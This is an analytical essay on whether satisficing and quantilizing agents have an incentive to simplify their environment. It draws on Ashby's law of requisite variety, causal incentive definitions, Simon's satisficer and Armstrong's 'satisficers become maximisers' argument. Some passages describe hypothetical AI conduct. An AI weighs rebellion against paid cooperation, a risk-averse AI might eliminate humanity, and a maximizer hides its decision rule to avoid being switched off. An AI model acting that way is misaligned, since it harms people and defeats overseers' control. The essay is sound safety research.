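# Whether satisficing and quantilizing agents lack the incentive to homogenize their environment

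## Variety, control and what counts as an incentive to simplify the world

A controller, such as a thermostat, a driver or an artificial agent, succeeds when it keeps some result within bounds despite changes in the world. It succeeds more often if the world can change in fewer ways. An agent that tries to succeed as often as possible therefore has a reason to make its surroundings more uniform, largely regardless of its purpose. For example, a farm manager who is paid according to yield benefits from identical fields planted with a single crop, and software that recommends posts benefits from readers whose tastes it can predict.

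This reason is strongest for a maximizer, an agent that always takes an action with the highest expected utility (the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability). Satisficers and quantilizers look safer. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, which can be defined in several ways. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a human, would take each action. Neither agent insists on the best plan available, so neither seems to need the most uniform world available. Whether they really lack the incentive to homogenize their environment depends partly on how much a simpler world helps a controller, which an old theorem addresses. It also depends on what counts as an incentive, which is a harder question.

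### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) presented it as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row. The other, R (for regulator), sees the row and picks a column. R wins if the cell where the row and column meet contains an outcome R wants.

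Some tables make this too easy. Ashby gave one with five rows and four columns in which the outcome *a* appears in every row, so R can always force it. To reach a general result, he set such tables aside and kept those in which no column contains the same outcome twice. If R sticks to one response in these tables, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so R has to change its move whenever D does to keep the outcome the same.

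Each column contains a given outcome at most once, so R can produce that outcome for at most as many rows as there are columns. Once D has played every row, the number of different outcomes is therefore at least the number of rows divided by the number of columns. Ashby's worked table has nine rows and three columns, so at least three outcomes must occur. In that table, R cannot get the number below five, because no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share an outcome.

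Ashby's word for these counts was variety: the number of distinct states something can be in, or the logarithm of that number, in bits. Eight states make three bits. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety. In Ashby's phrase, "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D". He also proved a version for probabilities, which measures variety by Claude Shannon's entropy instead of a simple count. This version has an extra term, the uncertainty that remains about R's move once D's is known, which raises the minimum entropy of the outcome. A regulator therefore gains no control by varying its moves without regard to the disturbance.

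Ashby pointed out that no experiment could overturn the law, because it is a statement about how letters can be arranged in a rectangle. Experiments can only supply the table to which the law is applied. The empirical question is therefore whether the table meets the assumption that no outcome repeats within a column, and real environments often violate it. If each outcome occurs k times in a column, the floor drops by log k. F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn call this drop "buffering" in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, and they reject the popular claim that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet finds food and escapes poisons in a fairly complex environment. So an agent with few responses does not always need a simple world, because a complex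 one may already provide enough buffering.

Size makes that less likely. Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted by Springer in 1991) deals with systems whose parts differ from one another and interact richly. Such systems contain far more information than those a physicist or chemist usually meets, and Ashby expected the limit on regulation to dominate the choice of strategy in them.

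### Three ways to regulate better

An agent that cannot keep every outcome within its target range can acquire more responses, accept more outcomes, or face fewer disturbances. Ashby illustrates the law of requisite variety with a press photographer who has twenty subjects, all different in exposure and distance, and whose camera needs at least twenty settings if the negatives are to come out alike. The photographer could also accept a few dark negatives, or could homogenize the subjects by lining them all up against the same wall in the same light, so that one setting would be enough.

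Ashby considered close variants of all three for a regulator that faces a very large system. He thought lower standards a "somewhat trivial solution", said little about a stronger regulator, and gave most of his attention to the case where the disturbances have less variety than they seemed to have. The regulator then discovers that the disturbances were never independent of one another and exploits the pattern. An agent that can act on the sources of disturbance can also impose a pattern where there was none. The inequality depends only on the size of V(disturbances), not on how it came to be small, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone else who lives in the environment.

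Walls and insulation are a borderline case. A disturbance here is a change in the environment that pushes outcomes off target unless the agent responds. With good insulation, a cold night is no longer a disturbance. One can describe this as buffering or as having fewer disturbances, and Ashby conceded that in large systems the boundary between the source of disturbances and the system they act on is often a matter of convenience. Under either description, the weather outside is as varied as before. Much of the worry about homogenizing concerns agents that would find it easier to change the weather than to insulate against it.

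A small example with eight equally likely disturbances, numbered d = 0 to 7, shows the trade-offs exactly. The agent sees which disturbance has occurred and chooses a response, r = 0 or r = 1. The outcome is (d − 3r) modulo 8, so the numbers wrap around and −1 counts as 7. The acceptable outcomes are 0, 1 and 2.

| Disturbance d | Outcome if r = 0 | Outcome if r = 1 | Can the agent succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
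| 0 | 0 | 5 | yes, with r = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | yes, with r = 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | yes, with r = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | yes, with r = 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | yes, with r = 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | yes, with r = 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | no |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | no |

Neither column repeats an outcome, so Ashby's condition holds. Eight disturbances divided by two responses leave at least four outcomes (three bits minus one bit leaves two bits), and only three are acceptable, so some failure is unavoidable. The agent can succeed on at most six of the eight disturbances, or 75% of the time.

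Each remedy works here. With a third response, r = 2, the agent could turn disturbance 6 into outcome 0 and disturbance 7 into outcome 1, so it would never fail. It could instead lower its standards, but it would have to accept two more outcomes, such as 3 and 4, because accepting only one more would fix only one of the two failures. If disturbances 6 and 7 no longer occurred, the agent's two existing responses would always succeed.

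Suppose an acceptable outcome is worth 1, any other outcome is worth 0, and removing 6 and 7 reduces utility by c. Leaving the world alone is worth 0.75, and removing the two disturbances is worth 1 − c, so a maximizer removes them whenever c is below 0.25. Any other value that 6 and 7 had, to anyone, affects this choice only if the utility function includes it. The gain also grows with each removal. If the remaining disturbances stay equally likely, removing 7 alone raises the success rate from 75% to about 86%, a gain of 11 points, and then removing 6 adds another 14.

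A maximizer gains from removing the disturbances it cannot handle, not from reducing variety as such. If disturbances 0 and 1 disappeared instead, the world would be just as much simpler, but the agent would then succeed on four of the remaining six disturbances, or 67%. A maximizer would use resources to prevent that. A world that contains only things the agent can handle may still be quite varied if the agent is capable enough.

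Ashby gave a second reason why a controller might welcome variety, which is that some of it is useful information. He distinguished variety that threatens an organism directly, which the organism must block, from variety it can use as information to help block the threat. It should take in as much of the second kind as it can process. Ashby used this distinction to explain why higher animals have sensitive skins, responsive nerves and often an instinct for play or curiosity, all of which bring in more variety than they immediately need. The example supports his explanation, since an agent that could not see d and always played r = 0 would succeed on three disturbances out of eight, while the sighted agent succeeds on six.

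This is somewhat reassuring, but perhaps not very, because information about disturbances is useful only while there are disturbances to respond to. If the world contained only 0, 1 and 2, the blind agent would also succeed every time and would gain nothing from being able to see.

### The variety of what?

Claims that an agent "reduces variety" are hard to assess without knowing whether they refer to the variety of disturbances, of outcomes, or of options open to the agent, which are easy to confuse. Ashby mentioned a driver steering along a winding lane. The bends in the lane are the disturbances, the car's distance from the verge is the outcome, and the positions of the steering wheel are among the driver's options. A good driver turns the wheel a great deal to keep the distance from the verge nearly constant. This reduces the variety of outcomes but leaves the lane unchanged, whereas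 homogenizing the environment would mean straightening the lane.

Regulation means keeping the variety of outcomes low, and nobody objects to that in a thermostat. Low variety also differs from success. In the example, an agent that aimed only to minimize the number of different outcomes could reach Ashby's lower bound of four by producing only 0, 2, 4 and 6, but it would succeed half the time. The agent that succeeds on 75% of disturbances produces at least five different outcomes.

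An agent that acquires money, tools or allies increases its own variety, and by Ashby's inequality this is a substitute for homogenizing its environment. The agent with a third response, for example, has nothing to gain from removing disturbances 6 and 7. But new options may include better ways to remove disturbances, so in practice giving the agent more power need not leave the environment any safer. An agent's tendency to seek options is a separate concern.

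### What an incentive is

The most careful definition of an incentive to control something comes from work on causal diagrams, in which arrows run from an agent's decision through the things it affects to the agent's utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X as follows. Take any optimal policy, meaning any rule for deciding that achieves the highest expected utility. Hold everything else as it is, but give X the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision d. If expected utility changes, and if the same is true of every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, with X_d for the value that X takes under d and both expectations conditional on what the agent has observed:

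E[U given X = X_d] ≠ E[U], for all optimal policies

*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) describes the same test with two copies of the decision. One copy acts on the world only through X, and the other acts in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, X is a tool.

The definition requires that the agent be able both to affect X and to gain from it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses chess to show why both are needed. Under an older definition, a chess program had an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could not bring that about. Under the newer definition, an incentive on X can exist only if the diagram has a path from the decision through X to utility.

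One of the applications that Everitt and colleagues discuss is very close to homogenizing. A recommender system chooses posts, the posts influence a user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks that the system maximizes. The system thus has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it might introduce posts that stir strong emotions, because a more emotional user may click more predictably. Their remedy is to change the objective, rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Satisficing and quantilizing instead keep the objective and change how the agent chooses.

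In the running example, let X be the set of disturbances that the world can produce, and suppose that removal reduces utility by 0.1. The optimal policy removes 6 and 7 and has an expected utility of 0.9. If the two disturbances were restored but the 0.1 were still deducted, expected utility would fall to 0.65. The maximizer therefore has an instrumental control incentive on X, as one would hope. If removal instead reduces utility by 0.3, the maximizer removes nothing and has an expected utility of 0.75. It still has the incentive under the definition, because removing 6 and 7 without the deduction would raise its expected utility to 1. The definition captures whether control over X matters to the agent, even when gaining that control would reduce utility overall. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

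The definition fits satisficers less well, because it refers only to optimal policies and a satisficer need not follow one. One could replace "all optimal policies" with "all acceptable policies". Suppose a satisficer accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.7, and removal reduces utility by 0.1. It can then accept either leaving the world alone (0.75) or removing 6 and 7 (0.9). Under both policies, changing the set of disturbances alters expected utility, so the satisficer has the incentive by the amended test, even though either policy would satisfy it. One could instead count only changes that move expected utility across the 0.7 threshold. The policy of leaving the world alone is then insensitive to the removal of 6 and 7, and the incentive disappears. Both amendments are fairly natural, but they give opposite results for an agent whose behaviour has not changed. The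 problem is more basic for quantilizers, because most of the actions a quantilizer might draw are not optimal, and a fact about all optimal policies implies nothing about them.

The definition also deliberately excludes side effects. If every optimal policy flattens the landscape but the flatness contributes nothing to utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the landscape. That is reasonable as an account of what an agent uses as a tool, but the landscape still ends up flat. A 2025 version of the work by Carey and colleagues adds a separate concept, the impact incentive, for what an agent will affect whether or not it intends to.

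### Four things that "lacks the incentive" can mean

When someone asserts that satisficers or quantilizers lack the incentive to homogenize their environment, the assertion could be any of these:

- The agent has no strict preference for simplifying. Given a plan that removes disturbances and a plan that does not, both good enough, it does not rank the simplifying plan higher.
- The agent has no tendency to simplify. It takes simplifying plans no more often than they occur among all the plans available to it.
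- The agent has an aversion to simplifying. It ranks a simplifying plan lower because the plan simplifies, and will give up something to avoid it.
- The agent does not in fact simplify, and the environment keeps its variety.

In ordinary usage an incentive is closest to a preference, and the case for satisficers usually starts from that meaning. The satisficer with a threshold of 0.7 has no strict preference between leaving 6 and 7 alone and removing them for a penalty of 0.1. But an indifferent agent still has to do something. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, and its search happens to reach simplifying plans first, it will simplify every time, which is a strong tendency without a preference.

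The absence of a tendency to simplify also does not guarantee that an agent will rarely simplify its environment. Suppose nine of ten acceptable plans remove some disturbance. An agent that picks among the ten with equal probability simplifies in nine cases out of ten. It has no tendency in the sense above, since it only reproduces the proportion already present among the plans, but the effect on the environment depends on that proportion.

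An aversion to simplifying the environment would be a safeguard, but neither agent's definition includes one. Neither "accept what is good enough" nor "draw from the best fraction q" penalizes removing a disturbance, so a designer who wants an aversion has to put it into the utility function, the standard of acceptability or the base distribution. Even an averse agent simplifies its environment if every acceptable plan does so, or if the benefit of simplifying outweighs its aversion.

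An agent's failure to simplify its environment is weak evidence about its incentives. The maximizer that faces a removal cost of 0.3 leaves 6 and 7 in place, just as an averse agent would, but it removes them if the cost falls to 0.2. The environment can also lose variety later without any incentive to simplify it. Suppose an agent with no preference about variety makes 200 separate decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of permanently removing some disturbance. The chance that the environment still has all its variety at the end is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13%.

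## Kinds of satisficing agent and what each gains from a simpler environment

The idea of an agent that settles for good enough comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Economists of his time usually assumed an "economic man" who knew his surroundings well, had stable preferences and could calculate which action best satisfied them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon reported growing doubts about this assumption. A year later, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, he asked how simple an organism's way of choosing could be and still keep it alive. He found that it could be very simple if the environment had the right structure.

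Simon imagined an organism that needs only food. It lives in a maze of branching paths, with heaps of food at a few randomly scattered branch points. The organism wanders until it sees a heap, walks to it, eats, and rests until it is hungry again. It does not compare heaps or estimate the chance of finding a better one further on.

Its chance of surviving from one meal to the next depends on four numbers. Let p be the chance that a branch point holds food, d the number of paths leading out of each point, v the number of moves ahead that the organism can see, and H the number of moves it can make between meals. Each move brings about d^v new points into view, and the organism has to see food within H − v moves if it is to reach the food in time. The chance of survival is therefore:

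1 − (1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v)

Suppose one point in a thousand holds food, three paths leave each point, and the organism sees four moves ahead and can make 50 moves between meals. Its chance of surviving to its next meal is then 97.6%, and seeing five moves ahead would raise that to 99.998%. A simulation loosely based on the paper, *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, also illustrates how much seeing farther ahead matters where food is rare.

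Two of the four numbers describe the organism and two describe its world. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory of limited rationality. A simpler structure can be worse for the organism, though. If only two paths left each point instead of three, the maze would be simpler, but the organism would see fewer places where food might be and would survive only 52% of the time. Doubling the amount of food would raise its chance of survival from 97.6% to 99.94%.

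Simon took the environment as given. An organism that could alter it might plant food everywhere instead of searching for it. Whether a satisficer would do this depends on what counts as "good enough", and people use "satisficer" for at least three different kinds of agent.

### The bounded-utility maximizer

A bounded-utility maximizer is a maximizer whose utility stops rising once it reaches a target. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, remarked that an agent content with a certain level of utility is a maximizer of this kind. The maximizer in the running example, which faces eight disturbances and can handle six, is another. Any acceptable outcome is worth 1 to it and nothing is worth more, yet it removes disturbances 6 and 7 whenever the penalty for doing so is less than 0.25. The cap limits how much a success is worth, but the agent can still gain from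 a simpler environment because it reduces the chance of failure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's pink-car argument in *Mild optimization* takes this further. Someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink. The AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the AI cannot be certain that it has succeeded, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of at least one pink car is still better than a plan with a 0.999 chance. The paint might peel, the AI's camera might be faulty, or a neighbour might repaint the car blue. The AI gains a little by ruling out each of these disturbances. If there is always a slightly better plan that takes slightly more energy, the AI will use all the energy it can get. The best plan might be to turn all reachable matter into pink cars, because that makes it slightly more likely that at least one car is pink.

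The running example doesn't show this, because once 6 and 7 are gone the agent succeeds every time and has nothing left to remove. Suppose that each round of simplification halves the chance of failure, starting from 25%. The first round lowers it by 12.5 percentage points, the second by 6.25 and the third by about 3.1, and it never reaches zero. If each round reduces utility by 0.001, the agent stops after seven rounds, with a 0.2% chance of failure, but if the rounds don't reduce utility, it never stops.

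An agent with a capped goal is more likely to give up nothing by guarding what it already has. If an agent wants as many pink cars as possible, any paint and energy it uses to guard the first car can't go toward making more. An agent that wants only one pink car has no other use for those resources, so unless its designer penalizes resource use, it might as well use them all to make sure it has that car.

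A reader of the newsletter from the research organisation Forethought suggested that training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility would stop them from using up the world's resources to check that they had measured a finished task correctly. If the diminishing utility applies to the task itself, the pink-car argument counts against this remedy. In that argument, the value of further cars has already fallen to zero, so the AI has nothing left to pursue except certainty about the first car.

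### Capped utility and risk

A cap also changes what an agent gains from a predictable world. Suppose a disturbance the agent cannot counter leaves it with either 0 or 20 units of something it values, with equal probability. A simplifying plan would remove the disturbance and guarantee 9 units.

| Utility function | Value of the gamble (0 or 20) | Value of a sure 9 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
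| Linear: every unit counts equally | 10 | 9 | leaves the disturbance in place |
| Capped: units beyond 10 count for nothing | 5 | 9 | removes the disturbance |
| All or nothing: 1 for reaching 15, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 | leaves the disturbance in place |

Suppose an agent can leave its environment complex and have an even chance of 20 units or nothing, or simplify it and get 9 units for certain. An agent with linear utility would lose one unit on average by simplifying. If its utility is capped at 10, the gamble is worth only 5, so simplifying gains it 4. For any cap between 9 and 20, the gamble is worth half the cap, so the agent simplifies if the cap is below 18. A designer who lowered the cap from 20 to 10, hoping for a less ambitious agent, would give it an incentive to homogenize its environment that it did not have before.

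The agent that maximizes its chance of reaching 15 has the opposite incentive. Without the disturbance it would get nine units and be certain to fail, so it needs the disturbance and would resist anyone who tried to remove it. Its utility is bounded too, since 20 units are no better to it than 15. The direction of the incentive depends on whether the predictable result reaches the target.

A utility function is concave if each additional unit adds no more utility than the one before, as with the cap of 10. An agent with concave utility never prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average for certain. The all-or-nothing function is not concave, because all of its utility comes from the fifteenth unit.

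Some researchers now want to give AIs concave utility on purpose. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by Forethought, recommend training AIs to approximate this function of their wealth w in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The function never exceeds 1, and its curvature gives the agent constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that it accepts the same bets however rich it is. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to such an agent. This risk aversion is meant to make deals possible with an AI whose goals its developers did not intend. Suppose that such an AI thinks a rebellion against humans has a 50% chance of success, and that there is a 51% chance humans would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A promise of about $394 would then be enough to make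 it cooperate, even if a successful rebellion would win it the universe. A co-author told a reader that this kind of risk aversion, unlike quantilizing, is compatible with maximizing expected utility. The AIs the paper describes are therefore bounded-utility maximizers.

Thornley and MacAskill discuss a motive that such an AI has to homogenize. Suppose it cares about the number of paperclips in the world and spends its pay on making some. Its activity slightly changes where people go and when they meet, and therefore which children are born, what those children later buy and which companies they found. The long-run number of paperclips could end up much higher or much lower as a result. An AI that had taken over the world would no longer depend on human personalities and decisions, so it would avoid most of this variance.

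Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this motive is tiny. In their example, a successful takeover yields 1,000 paperclips. The AI cooperates for a payment worth about 392.95 paperclips without the variance, and 393.18 is enough however large the variance is.

This is because takeover is itself a gamble. The variance multiplies the badness of every outcome except a successful takeover by the same factor. An AI that rebels fails half the time and is then fully exposed to the variance, so its average exposure is 0.5. An AI that cooperates is always exposed, but 51% of the time it receives its payment, and a payment of 393 paperclips reduces the badness to 1/51 of what it would otherwise be. Its average exposure is therefore 0.49 + 0.51/51, which is also 0.5. If the payment is larger, the variance hurts the cooperating AI less than the rebelling one.

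This is reassuring about takeover, but less so about plans that simplify the environment and rarely fail. Someone who plants a single crop in every field is unlikely to end up with the old variety of crops. If the AI's results vary according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an AI with this utility function would give up as much as 0.005σ² units to eliminate that variation, while a linear agent would give up nothing. That is 50 units when σ is 100, and 200 units when σ is 200.

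The amount a risk-averse agent would give up for a simpler environment also rises in proportion to its degree of risk aversion, which trainers may not control precisely. When Dhoot and colleagues trained four language models on written descriptions of a risk-averse character, one of them, Gemma-4-31B, was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the intended degree of risk aversion.

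Catastrophes matter even more than ordinary variation to an agent like this. Thornley and MacAskill consider a risk-averse AI that values only human welfare, and warn that it might wipe out humanity to rule out even very unlikely futures that would be worse than extinction. That would be an extreme way of homogenizing its environment. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare unless rules, laws and human instructions constrain that goal. Their advice implies that concave utility alone does not keep an agent from simplifying its environment. The effect of concave utility depends on what the agent values and what other constraints it has to respect.

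### The threshold satisficer

A threshold satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. In Armstrong's example, an agent values every paperclip equally and has a target of 9, which it meets once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. For the pink car, *Mild optimization* suggests a threshold of 0.95. Unlike the bounded-utility maximizer, this agent can paint the car, estimate a 95% chance of success and stop. It can also keep working, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success meets the threshold too.

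One of Armstrong's readers used a gamble to show how the threshold satisficer differs from a capped maximizer. A 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips. A satisficer with a target of 9 accepts the gamble, although it will almost certainly get nothing. A maximizer whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips assigns the gamble almost no value and makes nine paperclips instead. If x is the number of paperclips, the satisficer scores an option by min(E[x], 9), while the capped maximizer scores it by E[min(x, 9)].

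Risk alone therefore gives a threshold satisficer with linear utility no reason to simplify. The gamble on 0 or 20 units and the sure 9 both meet a target of 9. Only the gamble meets a target of 9.5, so a satisficer with that target would have to leave the disturbance in place.

In the running example, the threshold determines how much of the environment the agent has to simplify. Suppose the agent can remove disturbances without penalty and has only its two original responses.

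| Threshold | Leave the world alone (75%) | Remove 7 only (86%) | Remove 6 and 7 (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 0.8 | not acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 0.9 | not acceptable | not acceptable | acceptable |

A satisficer with a threshold of 0.7 is indifferent among all three plans, whereas a maximizer would remove both disturbances. At a threshold of 0.8, the satisficer needs to remove only one disturbance, and at 0.9 it has to remove both unless it can find a third response. If removing both reduced that plan's value by 0.15, to 0.85, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 would have to find the third response.

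More generally, let V₀ be the highest expected utility the agent can reach without simplifying its environment, V₁ the highest it can reach by simplifying, and t its threshold. If t is no higher than V₀, at least one acceptable plan leaves the environment alone. If t is above V₀ but no higher than V₁, every acceptable plan involves simplifying, so the satisficer will simplify just as a maximizer would. If t is above both, no plan is acceptable, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify what the agent does. The agent therefore lacks the incentive to simplify only if it can meet its threshold without doing so.

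This condition may be hard to guarantee because V₀ depends on the agent's abilities and on the world, and both can change after the designer has chosen t. If a ninth disturbance appeared that neither response could handle, the agent would succeed on six out of nine, or 67%. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.7, which did not need to simplify its environment before, would then have to. A third response would have the opposite effect, raising V₀ from 0.75 to 1 in the original world. A designer could set t very low to be safe, but an agent that accepts a 30% chance of success may not be worth building.

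### Two ways to lower standards

Ashby suggested that a regulator with too few responses could accept more outcomes. Accepting more outcomes affects an agent's incentives differently from accepting a lower chance of success.

Accepting more outcomes reduces an agent's incentive to simplify its environment because fewer failures are left to prevent. If the agent in the running example also accepted outcomes 3 and 4, it would never fail, and even a maximizer would gain nothing from a simpler environment. If it also accepted outcome 3 but not 4, a maximizer would still gain 12.5 points by removing disturbance 7.

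With the threshold lowered to 0.7, disturbances 6 and 7 still defeat the agent as often as before. The only change is that the agent accepts these failures, and anyone who relies on the agent has to accept them too.

In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) draws a related distinction about people, between satisficing, which is a way of choosing, and moderation, which concerns how much one wants. Someone who will settle for nothing less than being a millionaire by thirty may be a satisficer but is hardly moderate. Someone with small wants who looks for the best way to meet them is a moderate optimizer. The AI that wants one pink car is also a moderate optimizer, and its moderation does not protect anyone from its optimizing. An immoderate satisficer is no safer, because a high enough threshold can require it to simplify everything within reach.

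### Simon's searcher

Simon's satisficer differs somewhat from both of these agents. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes it as an agent that searches for an alternative that meets an aspiration level and does not optimize. The aspiration level works like a threshold, but the agent discovers its options one at a time and takes the first that meets it.

Schmidtz compares this to walking along a cafeteria line. The satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while the optimizer continues to the end of the line, or until time runs out, and takes the best meal. A subtler optimizer also weighs the chance of finding a better meal against the trouble of looking. It may stop at the same meal as the satisficer, but unlike the satisficer, it needs to estimate what lies further along the line.

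The searcher in the running example has an aspiration level of 0.7 and accepts the first plan that meets it. If that plan responds to all eight disturbances as they are, the searcher never considers removing any. This is stronger restraint than indifference, because the searcher never compares responding to the disturbances with removing them. However, the restraint depends entirely on the order of the search.

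A simpler environment still helps the searcher by making good enough plans easier to find. A policy in the running example assigns one of two responses to each of eight disturbances, so there are 256 policies. Only four succeed on six disturbances, reaching 0.7. An agent that examines policies in random order needs about 51 tries on average to find one of these. Without disturbances 6 and 7, there are 64 policies, and seven of them succeed on at least five of the remaining six disturbances. The average search then takes about eight tries.

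This benefit gives the agent an incentive only if the agent anticipates it. Simon's searcher does not estimate how much effort a search will take, so it has no reason to simplify the world to search less. Schmidtz's subtler optimizer takes that effort into account, so it might have such a reason. The difference between the two may be small in a machine that learns from experience, if its training rewards speed and it has found that searches are shorter in uniform surroundings.

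Aspiration levels can also change. In Simon's fuller account, they rise after success and fall after failure. Schmidtz describes a house hunter who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes and decides to aim higher. Suppose the searcher happens to remove disturbances 6 and 7, succeeds every time, and then moves its aspiration level halfway towards that result, from 0.7 to 0.85. If both disturbances returned, its success rate would fall back to the original 0.75 and it would have to remove at least one of them, although it would have accepted both at the start. Conversely, an agent that began at 0.9 and could not simplify its environment could lower its level after failures until 0.75 was enough.

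Schmidtz also explains why satisficing usually works well for people. A person has many goals, and settling for a good enough house or toothpaste leaves time and energy for the others. The broader goal of a good life limits how much time and energy the person will put into each narrow one. An AI with a single goal has no such limit, so it lacks the human reasons for stopping even if its designer gives it a human-like stopping rule.

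### Meeting a threshold over time

So far, each satisficer has judged a plan once. Many agents have to keep succeeding, and whether that restores the incentive to simplify the environment depends on how the requirement is worded. For example, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.7 might face the eight disturbances in ten separate rounds.

If the agent needs an average expected success rate of 70%, it can leave the world alone, because the rate is already 75% in every round. It can also do so if it needs a 70% chance of succeeding in at least seven rounds out of ten, since that chance is about 78%. But if it needs a 70% chance of succeeding in all ten rounds, its chance is less than 6% if it leaves the world alone, and only 21% if it removes disturbance 7. To reach 70%, it would have to succeed at least 96.5% of the time in each round, so it has to remove both disturbances or acquire a third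 response.

An even stricter rule would forbid the agent's expected utility from ever falling below the threshold, even after new information arrives. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one participant predicted that an agent under this rule would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no bad news could arrive. In the running example, the agent expects to succeed 75% of the time before it sees the disturbance. Once it sees disturbance 6, it knows that it will fail, and its expected utility drops to zero. But it cannot just avoid observing the disturbance, because an agent that cannot respond to the disturbance succeeds only 37.5% of the time. It could build a device that detects the disturbance and responds to it without reporting back to the agent, or it could remove disturbances 6 and 7 so that there would be no bad news to avoid.

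Simon's organism is in a similar position, because it has to find every meal. With a 97.6% chance of surviving to each next meal, it has only about a 9% chance of surviving a hundred meals. Its chance of surviving a hundred meals would rise to 99.8% if it could see one move further, or to 94% if there were twice as much food. An organism that planned a hundred meals ahead would have a strong reason to fill its maze with food if it could, even if its appetite were modest. Simon's organism would not add any food, because it plans no further than the food it can see.

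## Whether satisficers turn into maximizers or build them

A satisficer with a low enough threshold can leave its environment alone, but this protects the environment only while the agent remains a satisficer. An agent that can rewrite its own program could switch to a different decision rule, or it could keep its program and build a second agent that follows another rule. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer will often find it easiest to turn itself into a maximizer. Several comments on his post changed or limited the argument.

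### Armstrong's argument

The agent in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* is a threshold satisficer. If U is the utility function that the agent uses to judge its plans, the argument runs as follows:

- A maximizer of U secures at least as much expected U as a satisficer of U. The maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while the satisficer sometimes makes a worse one.
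- If the satisficer has a strategy that meets its threshold, it can therefore also meet the threshold by becoming a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self.
- For an agent that can improve itself, the rewrite is simple, while the strategy may be complicated. Rewriting itself is then the easier way to reach the threshold.
- A satisficer may therefore well become a maximizer. Unless its designers can reliably forbid every variant of this move, they should assume that it is as dangerous as a maximizer.

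Suppose the agent in the running example has a threshold of 0.7 and that removing disturbances 6 and 7 reduces utility by 0.1. The agent can respond to disturbances as they come, which yields a utility of 0.75, or become a maximizer, which would remove 6 and 7 and achieve 0.9. Both options meet the threshold, so the agent has no preference for or against becoming a maximizer.

### Does a maximizer always do at least as well?

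One commenter offered a counterexample to the claim that a maximizer secures at least as much expected U as a satisficer. An agent can have 20 paperclips for certain, or a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none. The commenter expected a maximizer to gamble and a satisficer to take the 20. But a threshold satisficer with a target of 9 accepts either option, because the gamble's expected number of paperclips is far above 9. The example fits a bounded-utility maximizer better. If its utility equals the number of paperclips up to a maximum of 9, the gamble has an expected utility of 8.1 and the certain 20 has a utility of 9, so the agent would lose expected utility by becoming a paperclip maximizer.

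Armstrong allowed for one exception, in which other agents penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. Suppose people recognize a maximizer with probability p and switch it off if they do, an outcome worth 0. In the running example, becoming a maximizer is then worth 0.9 × (1 − p), which falls below 0.7 once p exceeds about 22%.

The exception is narrow because it requires people to penalize how the agent decides, not just what it does. Another commenter suggested that a satisficer would make modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. A maximizer that expected such opposition would also make modest demands, as long as they had the highest expected utility. It would also gain from hiding how it makes decisions.

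A more practical difficulty is that searching for the best action can itself reduce utility. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, notes that a realistic agent can't compute the expected utility of every possible action. In the running example, a random search through the agent's 256 policies takes about 51 tries on average to find one that is good enough. If each try reduces utility by 0.0005 and the agent cannot remove disturbances, a satisficer ends up with about 0.72 on average, while an agent that checks all 256 policies ends up with 0.62, which is below the threshold. A maximizer that accounted for the utility lost to searching would stop early, and Armstrong's inequality would hold again, but such a maximizer may not be simple to write.

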